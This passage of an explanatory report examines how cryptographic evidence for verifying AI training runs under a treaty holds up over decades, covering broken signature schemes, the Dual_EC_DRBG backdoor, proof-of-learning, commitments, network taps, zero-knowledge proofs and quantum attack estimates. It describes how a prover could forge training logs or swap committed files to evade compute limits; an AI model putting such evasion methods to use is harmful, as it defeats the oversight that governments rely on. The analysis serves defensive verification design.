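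Some signature schemes let an outsider turn one valid signature into another on the same message. John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson warned in a reply to Moody that this can lead to duplicate receipts and corrupted logs. ECDSA has this weakness, but NIST designed ML-DSA to avoid it. Whichever scheme is used, a verifier who adds up chip-hours should count distinct reports rather than signatures.

### Rainbow, SIKE and Chen's algorithm

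Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005. It was one of three signature finalists in NIST's third round, along with Dilithium and Falcon. Rainbow's public key is a system of quadratic equations, and only someone who knows how the system was built can solve it easily. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a private key for the category 1 version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

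Rainbow was a layered version of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV). Rainbow's designers added the layers to make keys and signatures smaller, and Beullens's attack exploited the layers. The simpler UOV survived and is now one of the nine candidates in the new signature round.

SIKE was an encryption scheme that used maps between elliptic curves, with a basic design dating from 2011. NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack. Their program recovered a category 1 key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack was efficient at every key size, so using larger keys would not have helped. Alagic and colleagues report that attempts to repair SIKE failed or had weaknesses, and that its designers accepted that it was insecure.

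The attack used extra points that SIKE published along with each curve. Many related schemes, including the signature candidate SQIsign, don't publish such points, so the attack doesn't affect them. Castryck and Decru also relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The necessary mathematics therefore predated SIKE, but apparently nobody who knew the theorem well had thought to apply it.

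Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange. Anyone who recorded that traffic and broke the SIKE part in 2022 would still have had to break the elliptic-curve exchange to read it. Hybrid signatures apply the same principle. Two different algorithms sign the same data, and a verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid.

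In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), these problems were similar but not identical to those behind the new standards, and people worried that someone might extend the method. The algorithm was so complicated that experts needed time to work out its limits, and after ten days they found an error that made it fail.

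During those ten days, archive operators could not have known whether their lattice signatures were about to become doubtful. A cautious archive could have added a time stamp with a hash-based signature at once, and would have lost very little money when Chen's claim turned out to be wrong.

### Does age make an algorithm safe?

People often argue that an old algorithm is safe because so many have failed to break it. A common rule of thumb quantifies this. If we know only that an algorithm has survived t years, it has a t / (t + s) chance of surviving another s years under this rule.

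Under the rule, the McEliece encryption scheme, which dates from 1978, would in 2026 have a 48/68, or 71 percent, chance of lasting until 2046. The basic lattice problem behind ML-DSA, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, would have a 21/41, or 51 percent, chance. But RSA, published in 1977, would also have a 71 percent chance, although cryptographers know how a large quantum computer would break it. In July 2022, SIKE had a 92 percent chance of lasting another year under the rule, but it was broken in less than a month.

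NIST has become less confident even in McEliece, which is favoured mainly for its age. Attacks that recover a message have improved only modestly in decades, but Alagic and colleagues report significant progress during the fourth round on methods that target the structure of the key. Although these methods are still far from threatening real keys, NIST thinks they somewhat weaken the case that a long history guarantees long-term security. NIST declined to standardise the scheme mainly because it doubted that many people would use it, given public keys of 261,120 bytes or more.

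Surviving public review is good evidence that a scheme has no flaw that capable people would find with familiar methods. Many of the 82 submissions had such flaws and were dropped early. Surviving review is weaker evidence that a scheme will resist an attack from another branch of mathematics. At least two of the 15 schemes in the third round were broken on ordinary computers within two years of the round's start, after surviving more than two years of organised attack. That rate would be alarming for a record meant to last twenty years, but the 15 included experimental designs, and NIST chose neither of the two as a standard.

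The amount of informed attention a scheme has received seems to matter more than the number of years it has been studied. Simplicity helps too, because more people can understand a simple scheme well enough to attack it. In its call for proposals, NIST preferred simple schemes and was wary of designs repeatedly patched after attacks. Hash-based signatures do well by this standard, since a new attack on them would usually have to target the hash function itself, which an archive depends on anyway.

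### Review, deprecation and prohibition

NIST reviews FIPS 204 and 205 every five years. If it keeps to this schedule, it will have reviewed each four times by 2046, in 2029, 2034, 2039 and 2044. It can also act between reviews when someone finds an attack.

NIST usually retires an algorithm in stages. People may still use a deprecated algorithm if they accept some risk. They may no longer use a disallowed one to protect new data, though NIST may still permit "legacy use", which means checking existing signatures. In 2023, for example, NIST stopped approving new signatures with DSA, the algorithm that the test-ban network adopted in 1999, but people may still verify old ones.

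This rule is sensible for a government office that needs to open old files, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether an old signature is genuine. An archive should renew its time stamps when an algorithm is deprecated. NIST has proposed disallowing ECDSA after 2035, but that date is a target for replacing equipment, and ECDSA could be broken sooner.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

A rival state may accept that NIST's reviewers were competent and still worry that the US government influenced the result, as it has once before. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without any open competition. The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and nobody outside the NSA knew how the agency had chosen them.

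At each step the generator held a secret number s. It output most of the digits of the x-coordinate of s·Q, and took the x-coordinate of s·P as its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d with P = d·Q. From one output, that person could recover the point R = s·Q, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Then

d·R = d·s·Q = s·P,

which gives the next secret and every later output. Without d, the calculation is infeasible.

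Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST nevertheless kept the generator until 2013, when press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using it and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published proof that the NSA knew d.

If a chip used such a generator to sign training records with ECDSA, anyone who knew d could recover the private key, much as the Debian flaw exposed DSA keys. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers found that someone had replaced the point Q, which shows that a backdoor built for one government can end up working for another.

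ML-DSA has no equivalent of P and Q. Each signer's public key contains a random seed, which anyone can expand into that signer's matrix A using a public hash function. Because signers don't share a matrix, there isn't one that could hide a trapdoor for all users. By default, signing mixes fresh randomness with a secret value stored in the private key, which protects against a faulty random number generator at signing time. The generator must still work properly when the device creates the key.

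### China's algorithms

China's own cryptographic standards for commercial use include SM2 for elliptic-curve signatures, SM3 for 256-bit hashes and SM4 for encryption. Xiaoyun Wang, who led the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, helped design SM3. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has adopted both SM2 and SM3. A large quantum computer will break SM2, as it will ECDSA.

The Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research ran a competition for post-quantum schemes from 2018 to 2020. In February 2025, China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited researchers worldwide to propose new public-key algorithms, hash functions and ciphers. China may therefore end up with different standards from those of the United States, though the two sets could still rest on similar mathematics. For example, Aigis-sig, a signature scheme that won a prize in the earlier competition,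 is a lattice scheme closely related to Dilithium, so a breakthrough against one would quite likely damage the other.

### Which algorithms could two rival states accept?

The test-ban network is a hopeful precedent for rival states accepting American cryptography. Its organisation adopted an American signature standard in 1999, when Russia and China had both signed the treaty. But this was before the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, and suspicion has since grown, even among allies. In 2018, ISO delegates rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, partly because several countries didn't trust the agency's motives.

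The new standards have a better claim to be international. Most of Dilithium's designers worked in Europe, and NIST's *Public Comments on draft FIPS 205* (2023) includes comments from the Dutch government's communications-security agency. Still, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), only one of the 43 sets of comments on the encryption draft came from a foreign government agency. A state intending to rely on ML-DSA for a treaty would want its own cryptographers to study it for some years first.

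Adopting an ISO standard could mean that neither side has to accept the other's national standard, but it would also bring delay and possible confusion over versions. NIST declined to standardise McEliece while ISO was working on it, partly because the two bodies might have produced incompatible standards (Alagic et al.).

A hybrid signature is probably the easiest compromise. Each report would have one signature under an algorithm that the United States trusts and another under an algorithm that China trusts, and it would be valid only if both verified. A forger would have to break both, so neither side would need to trust the other's choice. For this to work, the algorithms should depend on different mathematics, so ML-DSA with a hash-based scheme would be a better pair than ML-DSA with Aigis-sig. ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-128s together would add about 11 kilobytes to each report, or 20 gigabytes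 for the whole example run.

If an algorithm needs fixed constants, the two states can generate them jointly. Each picks a random string and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments arrive, the states reveal their strings, hash them together and derive the constants from the hash by a public rule. Neither state can bias the constants as long as the commitments are binding. A state that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its string, so the two should agree on a penalty for that in advance.

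A hybrid signature offers much less protection if both private keys are in the same chip, because a prover who can extract one can probably extract the other. China's key would be safer in a separate logging device, which both states would need to inspect before the training run began.

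## Proposals for verifying training runs, 2021 to 2026

A verifier has to check some of the computation to find out whether the prover's checkpoints, data and code belong to one real training run, because even an unforgeable signature on a chip's report would not show that. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to check it, using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs as well as signatures. If someone broke a design's cryptography in 2040, the damage would depend mainly on who keeps the files and how the prover committed to them.

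### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed the earliest of these designs, meant for developers who needed to show that they owned a model or contractors who needed to show that they had trained one. During the run, the prover saves a training transcript, which consists of checkpoints, a list of the data points used to get from each checkpoint to the next, signatures of those data points, and settings such as the model's architecture.

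The verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares its result with the next recorded checkpoint. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), it accepts the step if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ the data, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because GPUs round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. On a calculator that keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 if the two fours are added first.

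The verifier has too little compute to repeat the whole run, so it can check only a sample of the steps. With 200 chips, a hundredth as many as the prover has, it would need about 100 hours to repeat one hour of the example run.

An archived transcript is reliable only if its hash function resists second preimages until the last dispute and forging a log takes about as much compute as real training. Nobody has proved the second condition. Suppose a prover that exceeded a compute limit wants a log of a shorter run. It could draw a straight line from random starting weights to the finished model, cut the line into steps shorter than ε, and record a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) so close to zero that rerunning an update barely moves the weights. The verifier's result would always be within ε of the next checkpoint, even though the logged training never took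 place.

A verifier could reject such an absurd learning rate, but forgers have subtler methods. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) cites an attack from August 2021, five months after the original proposal. Baker and colleagues still listed tests for fake code and data as an open research problem in 2025.

A time stamp gives only limited help against this kind of forgery. If someone in 2031 publishes a way to fake logs with little computation, an auditor has to consider whether the prover already knew it in 2026. For a signature scheme that cryptographers had studied for decades, the auditor could reasonably assume that the prover had not known of such an attack. But proof-of-learning was only five years old in 2026, and researchers had broken versions of it within months.

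### Snapshots and training data

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted proof-of-learning to government rules on large training runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The prover would keep enough information about each run to show how it produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large uncounted stock.

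The snapshots make it harder to leave a run out of the records. An inspector who finds weights on a chip can ask the prover for the transcript of the declared run that produced them. But the inspector has to trust the chip's firmware and root of trust, which a prover with physical access may be able to defeat.

Snapshots that stay on a chip are lost when the prover scraps it, so inspectors should collect them during the run and have them time-stamped. If inspectors keep only hashes, a second-preimage attack in 2040 would let the prover substitute a different snapshot, and perhaps a different transcript, that matches the old hash.

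In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) used the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a prover convince a verifier what data a model was trained on. Such a procedure could also establish how much compute the run used. They added two defences against false logs and reported that their procedures caught every attack known from the proof-of-learning literature.

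One defence requires the prover to commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which typically determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A forger who works backwards from a finished model then cannot choose a convenient starting point.

The other defence uses the fact that, for a short time after training on a piece of text, a neural network predicts that text slightly better than comparable text it has not seen. If the log assigns certain data to hour 500, the checkpoint from the end of that hour should predict those data unusually well. An auditor could still run this test in 2046, even if the signature schemes had been broken, provided that the checkpoint and data survived and their hashes still tied them to 2026. However, the evidence is statistical, and although the test caught all known attacks in 2023, a state could later develop a method that evades it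 and keep that method secret.

### Three commitments broken in 2040

In all these designs, the prover gives the verifier a commitment to something it wants to keep secret. No commitment can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding, so the choice of commitment determines whether the prover or the verifier is harmed when the mathematical problem behind it becomes easy to solve.

A prover can commit to a checkpoint m with a salted hash, H(r followed by m), where r is a random string called the salt. If second preimages become feasible in 2040, the prover can find a different checkpoint and salt with the same hash and claim to have committed to that checkpoint instead. The original checkpoint stays secret, because the 32-byte hash cannot contain the checkpoint's 800 gigabytes of information.

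Commitments to short messages need more care. If the message is only "yes" or "no", then with a 128-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, almost certainly only the true answer can match the hash, so someone who learned to invert the hash function could read it. With a 512-bit salt, which adds 48 bytes, each answer matches the hash for about 2^256 different salts. If the hash function behaves like a random one, even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which answer the prover chose.

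A Pedersen commitment uses a group in which everyone knows two elements, g and h, but nobody knows the number x for which h = g^x. The group has q elements. To commit to a number m, such as a checkpoint's hash, the prover picks a random r and publishes

c = g^m · h^r.

Every possible m' fits c for some r', so c reveals nothing about m. A prover who learns x can calculate the r' it needs:

r' = r + (m − m') / x (mod q).

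For example, g = 2 generates a group of 11 elements modulo 23, and the secret exponent x = 3 gives h = 2^3 = 8. A prover that commits to m = 4 with r = 5 publishes c = 2^4 · 8^5 mod 23 = 3. If it later learns x, it can claim that it committed to 9 and reveal r' = 7, because 2^9 · 8^7 mod 23 is also 3. In a group of realistic size, finding x is infeasible for today's computers but would be easy for a large quantum computer. Whoever chose g and h might also know x from the start, as the NSA may have known the secret behind Dual_EC_DRBG, so two rival states should generate them jointly.

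The prover could instead encrypt the checkpoint with a public key and hand over the encrypted file. With a suitable scheme, the file can decrypt to only one checkpoint, so the prover is bound permanently. But if someone breaks the encryption in 2040, anyone with a copy of the file can read the checkpoint. The encrypted file must also be at least as long as the checkpoint, since otherwise two different checkpoints would have to share the same encrypted file.

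| Commitment to one checkpoint | Size | Can the prover change its story after a break? | Can others read the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with a 512-bit salt | 32 bytes | Yes, if second preimages are feasible | No |
| Pedersen commitment to the checkpoint's hash | About 32 bytes | Yes | No |
| Public-key encryption | 800 GB | No | Yes |

For a record that has to last twenty years, a commitment that may stop binding is safer than one that may stop hiding, because only binding can be renewed. To renew a Pedersen commitment, the prover hashes the message m and the random value r together before the binding is broken, and has an independent party time-stamp the hash. If the prover opens the commitment in 2046, the m and r it reveals must match both the original commitment and the hash. The prover could have known only one valid pair before the break, so it cannot switch to another later.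 Renewal requires the prover's cooperation, and a treaty should treat a missed renewal as a failure to open the commitment.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a version of proof-of-learning that accepts the risk of disclosure. The developer sends encrypted checkpoints, the indices of the data used and the state of the optimiser (the method that updates the weights) to a data trust, an outside body that supplies the training data. The paper concedes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal their transcripts. In the example run, at least 1.7 petabytes of encrypted checkpoints would leave the developer's control, and no one could be sure that every copy was later destroyed.

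### Certificates for each workload

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that are meant to be largely independent: security features on the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three need no cryptography to produce evidence, so breaking a cryptographic scheme would not invalidate a witness's testimony. However, an engineer who worked on a run in 2026 may be hard to find in 2046 and may remember little about it.

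The on-chip layer would issue hardware-backed workload certificates. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training and where the weights and data will be in memory. Software verified by the chip's secure boot then either compares the declaration with the code and data moving through the machine immediately, or signs a log that the verifier tests later in a protected environment.

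A prover might try to hide a certificate that reveals too much. To prevent this, each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued and report the count with a fresh nonce. The prover might also connect chips without the logging software to chips that have it, and pass work between them unrecorded. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips could require certificates from each other before working together.

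Like any signed chip report, an archived certificate needs a time stamp from before its cryptography fails. Without one, an auditor can still repeat the check after a failure, and rely less on the chip's signature, if the prover kept the data and the data's hashes are still secure. If the verifier checked the job immediately and nobody kept the data, the archive contains only a signed verdict.

Baker and colleagues consider keeping sensitive data for only a few days, since the data may include medical records or classified intelligence. This would reduce the risk of leaks but leave nothing to re-examine decades later. They also suggest that the verifier could choose a random sample of hashes and have the prover store only the matching data. That would save space, but nobody could later investigate an allegation about the deleted data.

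The on-chip layer's proponents say it has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. The prover might need to replace insecure chips.

### Network taps and the prover's archive

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that does not rely on the AI chips. The working draft, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on AI risk, assumes that two rival states each distrust every processor they didn't make. The system would use existing parts, such as fibre splitters made by fusing two glass strands, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

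A tap on the cable into a group of AI servers hashes the passing traffic, signs the hashes and sends them out. A splitter gives the prover and the verifier the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the verifier's device isn't sending anything else. The tap doesn't timestamp its messages, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Each side instead records when the hashes arrive.

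Both sides keep the hashes, but only the prover keeps the plaintext, along with a manifest it writes to describe each stretch of traffic. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data. The prover takes that data into a sealed room in its own facility. There, at least three computers repeat the computation, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

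A verifier can check a random sample of records, just as it can inspect a random sample of servers. If a fraction p of the records is false, n checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of catching a prover that falsified 0.1 percent of its records, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks, however large the data centre is.

Since both sides receive the hashes, the tap's signature doesn't need to stay secure for decades. The two states could countersign a combined hash of each day's list and have it time-stamped. A break of the tap's signature scheme in 2040 would then do little harm, because neither side could add or remove an old hash without contradicting the dated list. The hash function must still resist second preimages, or the parties must renew the record before it stops doing so. Otherwise the prover could present different traffic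 that matches an old hash.

Cankaya's rule that confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form, protects the prover from a rival that stores encrypted data and decrypts it years later. A rival that has the list of hashes in 2040 would have only 32 bytes for each group of packets, not an encrypted copy of the model. The hashes would still need a secret salt or key to stop the rival from testing guesses about predictable traffic, and thieves could still break into the facility.

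The rule leaves the verifier dependent on records kept by the prover. Cankaya treats missing data as a failure of the challenge. That works for a check made a week later, but it would be harder to enforce under a treaty after twenty years, when the data might have been lost to a fire or a storage company's bankruptcy. If the penalty for losing files is lighter than the penalty for cheating, a prover that cheated has reason to destroy its files and report them lost.

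Storage cost is a weak reason for failing to keep checkpoints. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data processed by deployed models costs around 0.01 percent as much as processing it, assuming $90 for a 2-terabyte drive and $2 for an hour on an H100. At those prices, the example run would cost $86 million, and drives for its 1.7 petabytes of checkpoints would cost about $78,000. Repeating the training also requires the optimiser's state, which for the common Adam method adds two 32-bit numbers per parameter and increases the archive to 8.6 petabytes. Replacing the drives every five years would bring their cost over two decades to about $1.6 million, or just under 2 percent of the cost of the run, before electricity and staff.

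A prover could use secret sharing to protect its archive from fire without relying on a cipher. It would turn each file into three shares and store them in different places. Any two shares would restore the file, but one alone would reveal nothing about it, even to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Each share is as long as the file, so the archive would take up three times the space.

Old plaintext, unlike a signed verdict, can also become more useful with time. Cankaya points out that future software could screen old records again, so a cheating prover would have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

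The design suits serving a model to users better than training one. In training, most of the informative traffic passes between servers within the group, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or sample the very fast internal network. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He calls his analysis of possible attacks under-developed and leaves open how to install and power the taps securely.

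### A zero-knowledge blueprint

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover could use one to show that its training run stayed below 10^26 operations without letting anyone see the model, even in a sealed room. Cankaya treats this as a fallback because it requires so much computation. He cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, whereas training involves millions of far larger steps.

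In the June 2026 preprint *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang attribute the computational overhead of earlier systems to converting the model to exact arithmetic, which differs from what a GPU does, and then proving every operation. Their design would instead prove a random sample of the rounded operations the GPU actually performs.

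1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights, a description of every operation in a training step, and a limit on total operations.
2. The verifier picks random items from the dataset. The prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the prover publishes the hashes as a chain. Taps between the servers hash the traffic as independent evidence.
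4. The verifier, which committed to a secret random seed before the run, signs the end of the chain and reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the prover has to account for.
5. The prover repeats those steps on its GPUs. A checking program compares selected results with the published hashes and produces a combined proof of about 200 kilobytes.

Each proof also includes a running total of operations and shows that the total is still below the declared limit. A prover might use a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. If it used ten times the declared data, nine in ten of the requested data items would fail to match the commitment, so two requests would catch it 99 percent of the time. The taps would reveal extra steps because they would count more messages than the chain accounts for. These checks would not detect training on a second cluster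 that the verifier doesn't know about.

The verifier's seed has to stay hidden only until the chain is complete. If someone can open the commitment to that seed in 2040, they learn only a number that the verifier published years before. The prover's commitments, however, have to stay binding for as long as anyone may demand to see the data behind them.

If a prover had falsified 1 percent of all steps, checking 1,000 random steps would miss it about four times in 100,000. A prover that falsified one step in a million would escape detection 99.9 percent of the time, but it would gain almost nothing under a limit on total compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their method as good enough to detect bulk cheating and do not claim cryptographic certainty for every step.

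The paper estimates that training would cost 2 to 10 percent more, mostly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order. It estimates that producing the proofs would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, though this depends heavily on how much of each step the verifier checks. By its figures, a proof covering all layers of one step of a 405-billion-parameter model requires about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, the equations that the proof system checks. At the speed the paper assumes, 1,024 GPUs would take seven hours to produce one such proof and 300 days to produce 1,000, so most checks would have to cover much less than a whole step.

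The paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change a model's weights, for a full language model in a GPU's native arithmetic. If that is impossible, the design would need to change. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper estimates that a working prototype is possible in about three years.

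Hardware errors are another difficulty, because a cheating prover can blame them for a mismatch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect one silent error in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 430 to 4,300 in the example run. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing rates of up to 30 per billion hours, which would mean one or two in the same run. Their figure covers only certain memory errors, so the higher estimate is probably safer for planning. The parties to a treaty would have to agree in advance on how many unexplained errors to tolerate.

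The prover would keep the weights from the most recent 100 steps, or about 81 terabytes. For the verifier to check any step once the run had ended, the prover would need to keep every step's weights, or enough checkpoints and settings to reproduce them exactly. If the example run used 16 million tokens per step, it would have about 1.6 million steps, and storing the weights from all of them would take 1.3 exabytes. An auditor in 2046 would more likely have only the proofs made at the time, and perhaps some checkpoints.

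### When an old proof still counts

Proof systems based on elliptic curves produce very short proofs. A proof in the widely used Groth16 system can be under 200 bytes. Groth16 needs a setup in which someone generates public parameters from secret numbers and then destroys the numbers, because anyone who keeps them can prove false statements. In 2040, a large quantum computer could recover the numbers from the public parameters and forge a proof that any training run stayed below any compute limit. The old proofs would still reveal nothing about the model, because with an honest setup Groth16's secrecy doesn't depend on how much computing power an attacker has.

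Proof systems based on hashes, known as STARKs, need no secret setup and no elliptic curves. Cankaya cites a survey that describes them as post-quantum but with larger proofs. If the hash function is broken, forgers may again be able to prove false statements. The proofs may also reveal information they were meant to hide, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim secrecy only against attackers with limited computing power. A 200-kilobyte proof can reveal at most 200 kilobytes about the model, much less than an encrypted checkpoint could.

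The blueprint uses Poseidon, a newer hash function built from simple algebra, inside its proofs because checking SHA-256 there would take about 100 times as many constraints. Poseidon has had far less study than SHA-256, and its algebraic structure gives attackers additional methods to try. The paper says other suitable functions could replace it, but a replacement would only help new runs. An archive should therefore also time-stamp the proofs and any surviving files using SHA-256 or SHA-3.

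The blueprint also allows a Groth16 proof as an outer wrapper around the hash-based one. This saves space and is harmless in a live check. But a quantum computer could forge Groth16 proofs, so an archive that kept only the wrapper would then have no reliable evidence unless the wrapper had an earlier time stamp. Keeping the inner proof as well would add 200 kilobytes.

A proof of either type remains valid evidence after its cryptography is broken if a trusted time stamp shows that the proof existed before anyone could forge one. An auditor in 2046 can rerun the old checking program, and a successful check means that the statement was true in 2026. The archive therefore needs the statement, the program and its public parameters along with the proof. For Groth16, it also needs evidence that the setup was honest, because a prover who kept the secret numbers from the setup could have forged a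 proof in 2026 and obtained a genuine time stamp for it.

An interactive proof, in which the verifier sends questions and the prover answers, is weaker evidence for anyone other than the verifier. Because the proof is zero-knowledge, someone who knows the questions in advance can fake a convincing record of the exchange. An outside auditor would have to trust that the two parties did not fake it. The blueprint's proofs need no live questions once the seed is public, but the auditor still needs evidence that the prover didn't know the seed during the run. Time-stamped commitments can show that the seed came before the run, but not that nobody leaked it.

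Unlike any design that relies on a stored transcript, a dated proof remains valid if the prover loses the files. But it covers only the claim that the parties chose to prove at the time. For example, a 2026 proof that a run stayed below 10^26 operations would not help resolve a 2046 dispute about whether the run used a forbidden dataset.

### What exists in 2026

None of these designs is used to check large training runs today, and regulators still rely on self-reporting. Some components are in ordinary use, including attestation on AI chips, signed time stamps and hash trees. Network taps are common outside AI. Cankaya mentions 60 devices at the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse and a system for lawful wiretaps at roughly 100 American service providers. The owners of these taps trust them, but a verifier's tap would have to work in an opponent's building.

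Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data have been tested in experiments, but hardware-backed certificates, MIRI's complete system and the zero-knowledge blueprint are still proposals. Funding has been modest for equipment that a treaty might depend on. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification hardware, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general.

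| Design | Who keeps what | What has to hold, and until when | Effect of a later break |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Prover: transcript | Faking a log must have been costly at the time of the run; hashes must resist second preimages until the last dispute or renewal | A new way to fake logs casts doubt on old ones; a hash break lets the prover replace files |
| Shavit: weight snapshots | Chips, then inspectors: snapshots; prover: transcript | Firmware and root of trust during the run; any hashes until the last dispute or renewal | Undated snapshots become doubtful; the prover may fit a new transcript to an old hash |
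| Choi and colleagues: training data | Prover: data, checkpoints and seed | Commitments until the last dispute or renewal | The prover may change the seed or data; the overfitting test still works on files with a reliable date |
| Baker and colleagues: workload certificates | Verifier: certificates; prover: data, perhaps briefly | Chip keys and signatures until an independent time stamp; the stamps through renewal | Undated certificates become worthless; only surviving data allow a new check |
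| Cankaya: network taps | Both: hashes; prover: plaintext | Tap signatures until both sides have dated the list; hashes until the last dispute or renewal | The prover may replace traffic; the verifier gains no encrypted copy to read |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: zero-knowledge proofs | Public: hashes and proofs; prover: recent weights | Proof system until an independent time stamp; commitments for as long as anyone may open them | Undated proofs become worthless; dated ones still count, even without the files |

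## Quantum attack estimates and the replacement of keys in chips, 2019 to 2026

NVIDIA's H100 signs its attestation reports with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, and most other chips that can attest use elliptic curves or RSA. A large enough quantum computer could calculate either kind of private key from the public one. Nobody has built such a machine, but between 2019 and 2026 researchers cut its estimated size by a factor of at least 200. Archivists have to renew their records before the machine exists. After that, live checks will keep working only if the chips in use have new keys.

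### What Shor's algorithm calculates

An RSA public key contains a number N, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating pattern. Take N = 91 and list the powers of 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 91:

3, 9, 27, 81, 61, 1, 3, 9, …

The list repeats every six steps. Half of six is three, and 3^3 = 27. The numbers on either side of 27, 26 and 28, share the factors 13 and 7 with 91. This works because 26 × 28 = 27^2 − 1, which is a multiple of 91. Some starting numbers fail, and another has to be tried. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the private exponent. If the public exponent is 5, the private exponent is 29, because 5 × 29 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (13 − 1) × (7 − 1).

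For a 2,048-bit N, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold all the exponents in superposition and calculate their remainders in one pass. It can't read out all the remainders, but interference produces a measurement from which an ordinary computer can calculate the length of the pattern.

In an elliptic-curve scheme, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point Q = d·G, where everyone knows G. The algorithm looks for a pattern in x·G + y·Q. Since

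(x + d)·G + (y − 1)·Q = x·G + y·Q,

the result repeats whenever x rises by d and y falls by 1, and the size of that step is the private key. Whoever has d can sign anything the chip could sign. Hash functions have no such pattern, so quantum computers threaten them far less.

### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors. An error-correcting code combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. Researchers also count Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, because these gates take a lot of time and many qubits to run on an error-corrected machine.

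Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives the 2012 estimate for breaking RSA-2048 as a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to under one million in 2025. The last column below is the number of qubits multiplied by the running time.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
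| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | 5 million |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 3 million |
| Pinnacle, larger machine | 1 million | 8 hours | 330,000 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |
| Cat qubits, larger machine | 611,000 | 1.25 hours | 32,000 |

The quantum computer in Gidney's 2025 estimate would be a twentieth the size of the one in the 2019 estimate, but it would have to run fifteen times as long, so most of the reduction in size came from allowing more time. Machine size multiplied by running time fell more in 2026, with different methods of error correction.

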